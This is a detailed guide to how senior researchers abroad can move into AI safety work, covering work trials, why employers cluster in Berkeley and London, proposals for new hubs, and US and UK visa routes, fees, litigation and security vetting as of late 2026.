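The interviews are awkward to schedule. In winter, a 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. working day in Berkeley runs from 10:30 p.m. to 6:30 a.m. in Bengaluru, and a long technical interview at midnight is a poor test of anyone. If the interviewer started at 7 a.m., it would be 8:30 p.m. for the mathematician, which is tolerable. London is much easier because its mornings are India's afternoons. The neuroscientist in Munich could speak to Berkeley at 6 p.m. Munich time.

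The next step is the in-person trial. Two days of work in Berkeley would take most of a week with flights and jet lag. METR reimburses travel and lodging, so the main difficulties are finding the time, arranging cover at home and at work, and getting a visa, which may limit what a visitor can do or be paid for. METR has said it can be flexible about the in-person trial, so candidates who cannot travel should raise this early.

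An outsider with no former colleague in AI safety should probably travel if they can, because two days of working alongside METR's staff may be the best available substitute for a reference.

Longer trials would be much harder. METR's 2023 notice described an ideal trial of one to four weeks. Some organisations told MATS Research that they would like four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people as they do through longer fellowships. A recent graduate between jobs can spare a month, but a professor with lectures to give and doctoral students to supervise can usually do so only in the summer or on sabbatical, and a parent may not be able to at all.

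### Why employers cluster

Funders may have drawn the first organisations to the Bay Area. According to Ruby, in *The SF Bay Area*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to work on risks from AI, moved there in 2005. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, moved there from New York in 2013, and the major AI safety funder Coefficient Giving later grew out of it. By one informal account, both organisations moved to be closer to their donors. MIRI moved ten years before OpenAI existed, so the frontier labs cannot explain its move.

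Living near funders seems less important now. Scientists can apply for grants from home, and UK AISI's Alignment Project attracted applicants from 42 countries. Coefficient Giving also hires remotely.

The labs better explain the Bay Area's continued dominance. They employ many of the field's researchers, and other organisations want access to their staff and models. An evaluator does not have to be near the labs, since UK AISI tests frontier models from London. But the 80,000 Hours list gives both UK AISI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, a second location on the US West Coast, presumably because they find it useful to have people near the labs.

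The labs account for less of London's share of the jobs. *AI Engineering* (2026), one job board's tally of 4,931 AI jobs of all kinds, put 48 percent in the Bay Area and 11 percent in Europe. But London alone had nine of the technical safety adverts, nearly a third. Four of the nine came from UK AISI and only one from a frontier lab, so the British government's decision to build a large institute there has probably mattered a great deal. The labs may soon matter more. *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London* (Bowden, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to expand its team of 30 researchers in the city into its largest research hub outside the United States.

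Companies also go where they can find specialised staff. In 2023 the think tank Brookings found that nearly a quarter of US job postings in generative AI were in the Bay Area and more than 60 percent were in just ten metropolitan areas. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* also cites research showing that most disruptive technologies of the previous 20 years stayed concentrated where they began. This is a good reason to look for machine-learning engineers in San Francisco, but a weaker reason to look there for algebraic geometers, who work at universities all over the world.

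People in the hubs often emphasise informal exchange. *Location Discussion Takeaways* reports that its writer and a colleague had each worked for four organisations run by effective altruists or by rationalists, a community devoted to reasoning more clearly. It attributes this mobility to the large number of rationalists in the Bay Area. The colleague also thought it very unlikely that they would have relaunched the online forum LessWrong without knowing another member of the community socially. Such stories are plausible but weak evidence, because nobody knows which projects the same people would have started elsewhere.

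Research on other fields gives firmer support. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) followed about 110,000 American inventors. Those who moved to a city with many inventors in their field went on to produce more and better patents. *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) compared the teams behind 20 million papers and 4 million patents. Teams with members in different places were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place. Their members also shared less of the work of conceiving the research, which is the work safety employers say they need senior people to do.

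Neither study covered AI safety. Moretti's result supports locating researchers in large hubs, while the study of remote teams supports putting collaborators in the same building, whether in Berkeley or Bengaluru.

Many organisations pay for this kind of closeness. In its early years, METR worked from Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley. The *Head of Community and Partnerships* job at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, involves turning a new London office into a "central node" for the city's AI governance work. Their spending shows that they expect the contact to be useful, but not how much it affects their research.

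### The case for more hubs

The essay *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that the field loses experienced people in particular because it is geographically concentrated. A recent graduate can move to the Bay Area fairly easily, but someone with a partner, children and a settled career often can't, however worried they are about AI. A shared office in their own city could house remote staff, independent researchers and new organisations. People considering a switch could also meet others in the field there, and perhaps find a trusted colleague to give the recommendation employers want.

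The essay also warns of groupthink. According to the essay, the British and Bay Area communities have different priorities, and the resulting debate improves the work of both. This is an impression, but groupthink is a reasonable worry in a field with so few people and so little agreement about which approaches will work.

It then sets out four objections. Good hubs require a lot of work from people who could be doing other valuable work. A city without AI safety researchers has little use for an office, but it may struggle to attract them without one. Offices are expensive. A new hub might also draw people away from places where they would have achieved more.

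The last objection is the most serious, given Moretti's findings, but it applies only to people who would otherwise have moved to an existing hub. Hiring a tenured professor at a local office doesn't take a researcher away from the Bay Area if the professor would otherwise have stayed in topology.

The other problems look manageable. *Interested in working from a new Boston AI safety hub* asks for expressions of interest in a proposed shared office before its organisers decide whether to lease the space, which is a cheap way to find out whether enough people would come. To save founders' time, *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* proposes sending experienced organisers to a city for three to six months to start a hub, then having them mentor it remotely. It suggests that three or four hubs a year could start this way. One organiser could manage that many only if most stays were close to three months,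 and it is unclear how many hubs would survive after the organiser left.

Even if these plans succeed, they may do little for researchers outside North America and Europe. The essay's examples of promising cities without a hub are Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. Of the places it mentions as having a notable AI safety presence, Singapore is the closest to Bengaluru, at more than four hours by air. In autumn 2026, the 80,000 Hours list included only one employer in Asia, Concordia AI, which works on AI safety with a focus on China and had one open role.

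## Getting permission to work in the United States

For an established researcher with an offer from a US employer, the best first option is usually the O-1A, a temporary visa for people near the top of their field. It has no annual quota or lottery, and it isn't subject to either of the six-figure H-1B charges in the news since 2025. The next best option is usually an H-1B, the main temporary visa for professional jobs, through a university or research nonprofit. These employers can hire outside the H-1B quota, while frontier labs have to enter an annual lottery.

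Most of these routes begin with a petition, in which an employer asks US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to approve a particular person for a particular job. If that person is abroad, they then apply for a visa at a US consulate, which can delay or refuse it even after USCIS has approved the petition.

| Route | Main test | Who files | Basic government fees | Usual timing | Can a partner work? |
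|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-1A | Near the very top of a field | Employer or US agent | $1,655 (company), $530 (nonprofit) | Any time of year, a few months with preparation | No |
| H-1B, cap-exempt | Specialist job and matching degree | University or research nonprofit | $960 | Any time of year, a few months | Only after a green-card petition succeeds |
| H-1B, capped | Same, plus selection in the lottery | Any other employer | About $3,600 | Register in March, start in October | Same |
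| J-1 | Place on an exchange programme | Approved host institution | About $400, paid by the researcher | Weeks to a few months | Yes, with a permit |
| EB-1A green card | Sustained acclaim | The researcher | $1,015 | Months, then any queue | Yes, once resident |
| EB-1B green card | International recognition and a permanent research job | Employer | $1,315 (company), $715 (nonprofit) | Months, then any queue | Yes, once resident |
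| National interest waiver | Work of national importance | The researcher | $1,015 | Months, then any queue | Yes, once resident |

These fees come from the schedules in force in early 2026, so they are worth checking before filing. Only the J-1 figure includes consular charges, which are about $200 a person. None of the figures include premium processing or legal fees, and the legal fees may exceed all the other costs combined. Premium processing costs $2,965 and gets a first response from USCIS within 15 business days for most petitions and 45 for the national interest waiver. That response may be a request for more evidence.

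### O-1A: extraordinary ability

The O-1A is for people in the small percentage who have risen to the very top of their field. Without a prize on the scale of a Nobel, a candidate must meet at least three of eight criteria:

- national or international prizes for excellence
- membership of associations that require outstanding achievement
- coverage of the person's work in professional or major media
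- judging other people's work
- original contributions of major significance
- scholarly articles
- a critical role at a distinguished organisation
- high pay

Most full professors meet two of these criteria through publishing and refereeing. The third is often original contributions. A citation count isn't enough to show this, so letters from experts need to explain what other people did with the result. High pay can also count, and the O-1A rules accept future earnings, so a signed offer from a frontier lab may be evidence.

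A researcher who meets three criteria can still be refused, because the USCIS officer then weighs the whole record and may decide that the person is good but not at the top of the field. People changing fields face a second risk, because the O-1A admits people to continue working in their area of extraordinary ability. An officer may accept that a biologist is eminent but doubt that testing language models is biology.

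Researchers cannot file for themselves as individuals. An employer or agent must file for them and obtain an opinion from a peer group or an expert in the field. Approval lasts up to three years and can be extended, usually a year at a time, with no overall limit. Extensions may become less predictable. Officers have generally deferred to earlier approvals when the facts are unchanged, but Deshbandhu (2026), a Hindi newspaper, reports that the administration has proposed ending that practice for the H-1B and other skilled-worker visas.

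### H-1B through a cap-exempt employer

The H-1B's requirements are much lower. The job must normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a directly related speciality, and the candidate must have that degree or its equivalent. A professor has more than enough education, but it may be in the wrong subject. A mathematics doctorate easily fits a job on the theory of neural networks, while a philosopher hired for a general "research scientist" job would need a more careful explanation of how the degree relates to the work.

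Flexible hiring is welcoming to outsiders, but it can make permission to work harder to get, because an employer that accepts people from any background may struggle to show that the job requires a particular degree. Anthropic, for example, asks alignment applicants for a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience" and tells them that they don't need formal credentials.

Universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, nonprofit research organisations and government research organisations can file H-1B petitions outside the annual cap. To qualify as a research organisation, a safety nonprofit has to show that research is a fundamental part of its work, which is easier for a group that evaluates AI models than for a campaign group. Anthropic is subject to the cap because it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

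In 2024 METR told applicants for a research scientist job that it could "likely sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B visa". That statement is two years old and covered only one job, so candidates should ask METR what it can do now. They should ask any other nonprofit whether it has ever won a cap-exempt petition, since a new organisation may have the right kind of mission but no experience of proving it.

The exemption may change. Espinoza Jaen (2026) reports that a DHS plan to change who qualifies for it went to the White House for review on 24 August, before DHS had published the text. A narrower definition would probably hurt independent nonprofits more than universities.

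H-1B employers must also pay at least the "prevailing wage", a minimum the government sets by occupation, place and level of experience. In March the Department of Labor's *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026) proposed revising these minimums. The required wage could rise by an average of about $14,000 a year per worker, and universities and research nonprofits would have to pay it too, as Brown University (2026) warned its staff. The labs already pay far more than any likely minimum, but a nonprofit offering $120,000 in Berkeley has a smaller margin.

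The cap exemption depends on the employer, so a researcher who later leaves METR for Anthropic would normally have to enter the lottery. Someone who keeps a cap-exempt job, however, can hold a second H-1B job at a company without being counted under the cap, so a professor at Berkeley could work part-time for a lab if both employers filed petitions. H-1B status normally ends after six years, but workers waiting for a green card can often extend it.

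### The capped H-1B

USCIS's *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026) puts the annual H-1B cap at 65,000, plus 20,000 for people with a master's or higher degree from a US university. A doctorate from a university outside the US does not qualify someone for the extra 20,000.

Companies register candidates in March for jobs that start in October. Until 2026 the selection was random, but USCIS now gives better odds to higher-paid jobs. It sorts each offer into one of four wage levels for the occupation and area. A candidate gets four entries in the draw at the top level and one at the bottom, according to MU Visa Advisor, a blog for international students and staff.

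When DHS proposed this system, it projected that about 61 percent of candidates at the top level would be selected, compared with 15 percent at the bottom. A job paying $350,000 should reach the top level even in San Francisco, so the change helps the labs' recruits. Their odds may be even better now. Prokerala's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026) summarises a Congressional Research Service study that found a steep fall in applications from the largest technology companies. But even with a 61 percent chance, almost four in ten candidates would have to wait another year, and few people would resign a permanent post at that risk.

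Anthropic tells applicants that it sponsors visas but cannot do so successfully for every role and candidate. Once it makes an offer, it promises "every reasonable effort" to get the person a visa and has an immigration lawyer to help. Success is still partly outside its control, so a candidate should ask which visa Anthropic plans to use and what happens if the petition fails.

A few people have an easier alternative. Canadians and Mexicans in listed professions can use the TN visa, Australians can use the E-3, and Singaporeans and Chileans have their own H-1B quota. A lab can also hire someone in its London office and, after a year, try to transfer them to California on an L-1 visa. The L-1 has no cap and allows a spouse to work, but it requires a managerial job or specialised knowledge of the company.

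### The $100,000 payment

Since September 2025, the US government has tried in two ways to charge employers about $100,000 for each new H-1B worker. As of December 2026, neither charge is in force.

- **19 September 2025.** President Trump issued a proclamation that barred new H-1B workers from entering unless their employer paid $100,000. A month later USCIS limited this to new petitions for people outside the country, as AIP's *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, explains.
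- **23 December 2025.** A federal judge in Washington upheld the payment. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities appealed.
- **8 June 2026.** In a case brought by 20 states, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the payment was an unlawful tax and struck down the policy nationwide. The judge soon put that ruling on hold, so the payment briefly returned.
- **24 July 2026.** The federal appeals court in Boston refused to keep the payment in place during the government's appeal.
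- **25 August 2026.** DHS published a separate proposal, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), for a $103,265 fee on every capped petition.
- **18 September 2026.** Trump renewed the original payment for another year in The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026).
- **30 September 2026.** A federal judge in California blocked agencies from enforcing either the original payment or the renewal.

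According to AIP's guide, updated on 23 November, DHS has suspended the $100,000 payment while the cases continue. Employers can therefore file H-1B petitions now without paying it, even for people abroad. But the Justice Action Center, which represents plaintiffs in the California case, points out that the judge blocked the agencies' policies, not the proclamation itself.

The payment could return. Brown Immigration Law expects the Boston appeal to run into 2027 (*President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027*, last updated September 2026). The Washington ruling in the government's favour is also under appeal, and the appeals court heard arguments in March, according to the law firm Ogletree. Barnes & Thornburg suggests in *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision* (2026) that the conflict between the Washington and Massachusetts rulings could take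 the dispute to the Supreme Court.

The two charges would fall on different people.

| Hire | $100,000 payment (blocked) | $103,265 fee (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| University or research nonprofit hires someone abroad | Yes | No |
| Lab hires someone abroad under the cap | Yes | Yes |
| Lab hires a foreign student already in the US under the cap | No | Yes |
| Worker on a capped H-1B extends it or changes employer | No | No |
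| Any employer hires someone on an O-1A | No | No |

The blocked fee is the greater threat to an established scientist abroad because, if enforced, it would close off the cheap route through a research nonprofit. The government could grant exceptions, but an employer had to get one before filing by showing that the hire was in the national interest, that no American was available, that the person posed no threat, and that charging the fee would significantly undermine US interests. An employer would struggle to show all this for a newcomer to the field.

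Nonprofits would be exempt from the proposed fee. Other employers would owe it on top of any other payment, so a lab hiring someone from abroad under the cap could owe $203,265 if both charges took effect. Comments on the proposal closed on 24 September (McKenzie, 2026). Ogletree notes that the fee would apply to capped petitions filed in 2027 if DHS finalises it in time. AIP expects lawsuits because the law ties immigration fees to the cost of processing cases, and DHS is counting the costs of several other departments.

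Companies that pay researchers half a million dollars a year could afford either charge for someone they badly wanted. But only 85 employers had paid the $100,000 by 15 February 2026, according to a government court filing cited in Best Law Firms' *Court Blocks $100K H-1B Fee*. Most employers seem to have avoided the fee by hiring people already in the country, using other visas or not hiring.

### J-1: a research visit

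The J-1 visa suits a professor who wants to try AI safety for a year without resigning. Its research scholar category allows stays of up to five years at an approved host, usually a university or research institute. The host checks the person's qualifications, funding and English, then issues the form needed for the visa application. The number of visas isn't capped, and the visitor can stay on their home employer's payroll. The J-1 doesn't suit a permanent job, and a lab or small nonprofit would probably need a university to act as host.

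Some J-1 visitors must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B, an L-1 or a green card. This home-residence rule applies to people whose visit was funded by the US or their own government, to foreign doctors in clinical training, and to people whose skills are on a US list of skills their country needs. The United States took India off that list in December 2024, and Germany isn't on it. The mathematician in Bengaluru and the neuroscientist in Munich would therefore trigger the rule mainly by accepting government funding, which can include a Fulbright grant.

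The J-1 home-residence rule doesn't prevent someone from getting an O-1A, but they must apply for it at a consulate abroad. They can also request a waiver of the rule, often with a statement from their own government that it has no objection. A waiver takes months, and visitors who received US government funding rarely get one through such a statement. Anyone hoping to stay should check the J-1 paperwork before accepting a grant.

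A separate rule bars anyone who has finished a research scholar programme from starting another for two years, so a three-month visit as a research scholar can delay a longer one. Visits of up to six months have their own category, which does not trigger the bar.

DHS also tried to give J-1 visitors fixed periods of stay instead of letting them remain as long as their programme lasts. It published the rule in July, to take effect on 15 September, according to Nixon Peabody's *DHS finalizes rule replacing duration of status* (2026). The University of Alabama's *Elimination of Duration-of-Status for F & J Visa Holders* reports that a federal court blocked the rule nationwide on 14 September and that DHS has appealed.

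### Permanent residence and the queue by country of birth

A green card gives its holder permanent residence and the right to work for almost any employer. Senior researchers have three main routes to getting one.

The EB-1A resembles the O-1A but requires sustained national or international acclaim. Candidates must meet at least three of ten criteria and then persuade an officer that their whole record is strong enough. They can file for themselves without a job offer, but they must plan to keep working in their field. Having an O-1A does not guarantee approval. A lab's salary offer also helps less than it does for an O-1A, because officers assess pay the candidate has already earned.

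The EB-1B is for professors and researchers with international recognition and at least three years of experience. Applicants need to meet only two of six criteria, but an employer must file the petition and offer a permanent research post. A private employer also needs at least three full-time researchers and a record of achievement. Frontier labs and the larger nonprofits should meet those conditions, but a start-up might not.

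The national interest waiver is for people with an advanced degree or exceptional ability. They must show that their proposed work has substantial merit and national importance, that they are well placed to advance it, and that the country would benefit from waiving the usual job offer and labour market test. AI safety fits the first condition well. A newcomer will find the second harder, because an interesting plan doesn't show that they can carry it out. Funding or letters from people who intend to use the work would help. Approval rates have fallen sharply since 2023, so older successful applications are a poor guide to an applicant's chances now.

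An approved petition only gives the applicant a place in the queue for a green card. People born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7 percent of employment-based green cards in a year, whatever passport they now hold. At the end of 2025, the EB-1 queue for people born in India had reached those who applied in early 2022, and the queue for EB-2, the category that includes the national interest waiver, had reached those who applied in 2013. These dates change monthly and sometimes move backwards.

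The neuroscientist, born in Germany, would have faced no EB-1 queue at that time and a wait of about two years in EB-2. An Indian-born scientist with German citizenship would have been in the queue for people born in India. Married applicants can use either spouse's country of birth.

### Entry suspensions and consular delays

A December 2025 proclamation fully or partly suspended entry for nationals of 39 countries. Nigeria's partial suspension covered green cards, visitor visas and J-1s, but not the O-1A or H-1B. A Nigerian philosopher could therefore still take a US job on an O-1A in principle, but could not first come on a visitor visa for a work trial. For nationals of countries under full suspension, including Iran, the proclamation closed nearly every route described here.

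USCIS also froze decisions on applications from nationals of 39 countries. A federal court struck down the freeze in June 2026, according to Grossman Young's *Major Litigation Update* (2026). The ruling allows USCIS to approve a petition but does not remove the ban on entry, so someone abroad could have an approved petition and no visa. In January 2026 the State Department separately paused green-card visas for nationals of 75 countries, including Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan but not India. These lists have changed often, so anyone affected should check them before paying a lawyer to prepare a petition.

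In December 2025 US consulates began reviewing the online activity of all H-1B applicants and their families, and consulates in India postponed many interviews by months. Applicants can no longer easily avoid a backlog by applying in a third country, because since September 2025 the State Department has expected them to apply where they live or hold citizenship. An employer can pay USCIS for a fast decision, but consulates offer no equivalent service.

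### Whether a partner can work

A partner usually has to be a legal spouse to be admitted as a dependant. An O-1A holder's spouse can live and study in the United States but needs their own work visa to work there. A J-1 holder's spouse can apply for a work permit, provided the J-1 holder doesn't need the income for support.

The spouse of an H-1B holder can work only once the holder has an approved green-card petition or has extended the H-1B beyond six years while seeking a green card. An approved petition is enough even if the green card is many years away. This can make the H-1B better than the O-1A for a couple with two careers.

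The spouse also has to renew the permit on time. Deshbandhu reported in October that the administration had finalised a rule ending automatic renewal of work permits for several groups, including H-1B spouses. Many people could previously keep working while USCIS considered their renewal, but now a slow decision can force a spouse to stop work.

### What a visitor may do at a work trial

A business visitor can attend job interviews, meetings and conferences, and the host can reimburse travel. Visitors cannot work for a US employer, and even unpaid work may be illegal. Germans can usually visit for up to 90 days without a visa. Indians need a B-1 visa, and the wait for a visa interview can be longer than an employer will hold a vacancy open.

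METR's two-day trial falls between an interview and a job. It is safest if the candidate does a test exercise that METR won't use and is reimbursed only for expenses. Fixing a bug in a live evaluation for a daily wage looks much more like employment. US law lets universities and nonprofit research organisations pay visitors for usual academic activity lasting up to nine days, but this rule was designed for activities like guest lectures and may not cover a hiring test.

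A four-week trial on the employer's real projects would almost certainly need a work visa. Candidates who do the trial remotely from their home country avoid US immigration rules, though their university and local tax office may have their own rules. Candidates should get the employer's lawyer to describe the visit in writing and give the same description at the border. Misrepresenting the purpose of a trip can lead to a permanent bar on entering the country.

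### Two routes for the mathematician in Bengaluru

Suppose that on 15 January 2027 the mathematician receives two job offers involving singular learning theory, one from a lab in San Francisco and one from a research nonprofit in Berkeley. The mathematician edits a journal and has published 45 papers, won a national prize and proved a theorem about singularities that several other groups have used. The offers, record and dates are invented.

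| Step | O-1A with the lab | Cap-exempt H-1B with the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About ten weeks for letters and a peer opinion | About four weeks for the wage filing and proof of exemption |
| Petition filed | 1 April | 16 February |
| Employer's fees, with premium processing | $4,620 | $3,925 |
| First response due | 22 April | 9 March |
| Visa fees for a family of four | $820 | $820 |
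| Earliest realistic move | June | May |

A request for more evidence could push the O-1A decision into August. Consular delays could add months to either route. Each family member may also owe a $250 "visa integrity fee" that Congress created in 2025.

For the O-1A, the lawyer first has to name the mathematician's field. The mathematics of singularities and its applications would be a better choice than algebraic geometry or AI safety, because it covers both the mathematician's publications and the job. The record in algebraic geometry is excellent, but the job may look like a different occupation, and the mathematician has published nothing in AI safety.

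Singular learning theory measures the complexity of a neural network with a quantity that geometers already used to describe how badly behaved a singular point is. The lab should explain which parts of the job need that mathematics. Geometers can then write about the mathematician's standing, and researchers in learning theory can explain why results like these matter to them. The letter-writers don't have to be former colleagues, and independent experts are often more convincing. So not having a collaborator in AI safety, which is a serious handicap in getting hired, matters much less for getting permission to work.

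The petitioner can use the prize, the editing, the papers and the theorem to argue four criteria. The lab's salary could support a fifth, but only if the officer compares it with what mathematicians earn, since it would be ordinary among AI researchers. The argument would be much weaker if the job consisted mostly of writing software for evaluations.

The H-1B needs only a short explanation of why the job requires a mathematics degree. The main risk is that a court could revive the $100,000 payment before 16 February. The nonprofit could then owe it because the mathematician is outside the United States. The proposed $103,265 fee would not apply.

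On immigration grounds alone, the nonprofit is probably the better choice if the spouse wants to work. The mathematician could file for a national interest waiver in February, for $3,980 with premium processing, and might have an answer by late April. If USCIS approved it, the spouse could apply for a work permit soon after the family arrived on H-1B and dependant visas. The permit would cost about $500 and might take several months. The waiver would be of little use for getting a green card, because people born in India face a queue of more than ten years.

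The mathematician should also consider an EB-1A petition for a green card, which can use much of the same evidence as the O-1A. If the EB-1 queue for India stays as long as it was at the end of 2025, a petition filed in spring 2027 would lead to a green card in about 2031. Either child could lose the right to a green card through the parents by turning 21 before then, although the law subtracts from the child's age the time USCIS took to decide the petition.

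## Getting permission to work in Britain and other countries

Britain is easier for an established researcher to enter than the United States, but it charges families far more. The best route is usually the Global Talent visa, which needs no sponsor, has no annual cap and lets a partner work. A family of four pays about £21,000 upfront for a five-year stay. Several other countries charge a few hundred pounds but have far fewer AI safety jobs.

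### The Global Talent visa

Britain issued 6,655 talent visas in 2025, mostly to academics, according to Times Higher Education's *UK talent visas stagnate as MAC review gets under way* (2026). Applying for one takes four steps.

1. **Choose an endorsement route.** A recognised body must first confirm that the applicant is a leader or potential leader in their field. British Academy's *Global Talent Visa* describes four ways for researchers to get this endorsement: a research job at an approved UK university or institute, an approved individual fellowship, a named place on a grant from an approved funder, or peer review. Winners of certain major prizes can skip this step.
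2. **Gather evidence.** For the first three routes, this is mainly proof of the job, fellowship or grant. Peer review requires much more.
3. **Apply for endorsement.** This costs £561. A decision usually takes two weeks, or five for peer review, according to the government's guide, *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader*. Applicants can ask for a review of a refusal, but they don't get the fee back.
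4. **Apply for the visa.** This costs another £205, and applicants must do it within three months of being endorsed. A decision usually takes three weeks from abroad.

A job at a frontier lab or a safety nonprofit usually doesn't qualify for the first route, because the employer is not a university or an approved institute. The grant route recently opened to more companies, including AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover (Ingham, 2026, *More than 100 companies added to Global Talent visa host list*). An AI safety employer might also be on the host list, but the researcher would still need a qualifying grant.

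Most people joining a lab or nonprofit would therefore need peer review, which doesn't require a job offer. Applicants need a letter from an eminent researcher who lives in Britain and knows their work. They also need proof of their standing, such as a major international prize, membership of a national academy, or a recommendation from a senior figure at a reputable UK research organisation.

A geometer in Bengaluru would apply to the Royal Society, which would judge their record in mathematics. Britain has many eminent geometers who could write the supporting letter. A philosopher in Lagos could apply through the British Academy, which covers the humanities and social sciences.

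People who change fields may have more trouble when they renew their visas. *Apply for the Global Talent visa*, another government guide, says that holders must show they have earned money in their expert field while in Britain. If the Royal Society endorsed a mathematician for geometry and she then spent five years testing language models, she might have to explain how the two are connected. It would help to describe the planned work on neural networks in the original application and to keep a record of the mathematics involved.

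Another version covers digital technology, including AI. *Work in the UK as a leader in digital technology* says that "potential leaders" usually have less than five years' experience in technology but may have had a longer career in something else. That could suit a physicist who has already spent three years in machine learning. Someone who has not yet started in the field would do better to rely on their scientific record.

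### The Skilled Worker visa

This visa requires a job with an employer that holds a sponsor licence. The licence costs £611 for a small employer and £1,682 for a large one, according to the law firm Morgan Smith Immigration. Universities and the big labs generally have one, but a new nonprofit may not, and getting one could add a couple of months.

The job must pay at least £41,700 or the "going rate" for the occupation, whichever is higher, though people with a relevant doctorate can sometimes qualify on less. UK AISI's lowest technical salary, £65,000, is well above the general threshold. The going rates should matter less from spring 2027, when the government will cut them from the median wage in each occupation to the 25th percentile, as EIN's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’* reported in October. The government will also update the general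 threshold.

Indian citizens and many others also need a security certificate, known as ATAS, for some research jobs in sensitive subjects. It is free but can take several weeks. The Global Talent visa doesn't require one.

The main disadvantage of a Skilled Worker visa is that it depends on the employer. Someone moving from a university to a lab needs the lab to sponsor them and must make a new application. Someone who loses their job usually has about 60 days to find another sponsor, though the government plans to give the most highly skilled workers up to six months. Global Talent holders can change jobs, work for themselves or stop working without telling the Home Office, the interior ministry. This makes the visa much better suited to someone working at a nonprofit whose funding might run out.

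### What the visas cost

Most of the cost is the health surcharge, which each family member pays in advance for every year of the visa. It is £1,035 a year for an adult and £776 for a child, according to University of Oxford's *Endorsement and visa fees*. For five years, the totals are:

- **Global Talent, one person:** £766 in fees and £5,175 in surcharge, or £5,941.
- **Global Talent, two adults and two children:** £3,064 in fees and £18,110 in surcharge, or £21,174.
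- **Skilled Worker, one person applying from abroad:** £1,618 in fees and £5,175 in surcharge, or £6,793.
- **Skilled Worker, the same family:** £6,472 in fees and £18,110 in surcharge, or £24,582.

These sums use the fees that took effect in April 2026. The government has published a newer fee table, dated 8 October, so applicants should check the amounts. For the mathematician, £21,174 is nearly a year's pay at the bottom of the Indian scale for professors. Global Talent applicants can choose a shorter visa. Three years would cost the family £13,930, but they would have to pay again to renew.

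Employers often repay some of the visa costs. The University of Surrey promises to do so, but applicants who go through peer review must show that they applied because of a job offer from Surrey (*Global Talent visa*). Anyone counting on such a policy is therefore safer getting the offer before applying. The University of Oxford also has a loan scheme for visa costs, though it excludes staff employed only by a college (*Global Talent visa costs*). The government's £54 million Global Talent Fund, launched in 2025, was designed to cover visa and relocation costs at a dozen research institutions, and applicants could ask whether any of that money is left.

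In June ministers also promised to reimburse visa fees for high-growth firms that hire from abroad (Koopman, 2026, *Britain to offer visa refunds to woo tech scale-ups*). That might help a start-up, but universities, charities and UK AISI don't seem to be the intended recipients.

Candidates who use the Global Talent visa have a good argument for reimbursement, because their choice of visa saves the employer money. To sponsor a Skilled Worker for five years, a large employer normally pays £525 for a certificate and £6,600 in "skills charge", a levy on hiring from abroad. The total of £7,125 is more than the whole cost of a Global Talent visa for one person. The argument is weaker for charities, which pay a much lower skills charge, and for some research occupations, which are exempt from it.

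### Partners, parents and settlement

Partners can do almost any job on either visa. Unmarried couples must show that they have been in a relationship for at least two years. Neither visa covers parents, so the mathematician could not bring the parent who needs care.

Settlement, the British equivalent of a green card, costs £3,226 per person. That is £2,703 more than the government spends on processing an application, according to the Migration Observatory's *Immigration fees in the UK*. Researchers with a Global Talent visa can currently apply after three years, and Skilled Workers after five.

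The British government is making most migrants wait longer for settlement. The Home Office's *A Fairer Pathway to Settlement* (2026) raises the baseline wait from five years to ten, with shorter waits for people who contribute more. Salmon (2026) explains in *How earned settlement will affect UK research* that people earning more than £125,000 will be able to settle after three years, and those who earned at least £50,271 in three of the previous five years will be able to settle after five. A separate "highest talent group" will also wait three years. It will probably include researchers on Global Talent visas, but the government has not yet defined it.

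Under these rules, someone on Anthropic's advertised London salary could settle after three years on either visa. A Skilled Worker at the bottom of UK AISI's scale would wait five years. A Skilled Worker on £45,500, the bottom of the range for the Alan Turing Institute post, could wait ten years and would have to keep paying for visas in the meantime.

Current guidance makes the partners of Global Talent holders wait five years to settle, but the new plan would let partners who arrive together settle together. A partner who comes later would have to complete the full waiting period, which matters for couples planning to move in stages.

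The government intends to apply the changes to people already in Britain, but much of the detail is still missing. On 3 December the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee asked the home secretary, in *Earned Settlement* (2026), which measures would come into force and when. The Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the government, concluded in November that Global Talent was largely meeting its objectives and needed only small changes, according to EIN's *Migration Advisory Committee recommends abolishing Innovator Founder visa over poor business performance*. That conclusion may have made the three-year route safer.

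### Security vetting at UK AISI

A visa lets a foreign professor work in Britain, but to join UK AISI, which is part of the civil service, they must also meet nationality requirements and pass vetting.

Most civil service jobs are open to British and Irish citizens, and to Commonwealth citizens who have the right to work. Citizens of EU countries generally qualify only if they have "settled" or "pre-settled" status, which mostly went to people who lived in Britain before 2021. The standard rules therefore favour the mathematician from India, a Commonwealth country, over the neuroscientist from Germany. UK AISI has told applicants it may be able to hire people of any nationality, so it is still worth the neuroscientist applying. Some sensitive government posts are reserved for British citizens.

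The vetting depends on the job. Everyone needs the baseline check, which covers identity, the right to work, criminal record and recent employment. UK AISI has also strongly preferred people who could pass a counter-terrorist check, and some of its jobs require a higher level of vetting. As a guide, applicants should have lived in Britain for three years for the counter-terrorist check, five for security clearance and ten for developed vetting, the highest of these levels. Officials need enough records to check, so someone who has lived abroad may struggle to pass even with a clean history. The residence periods are not absolute, and a recruiter can say how strictly they apply to a particular job.

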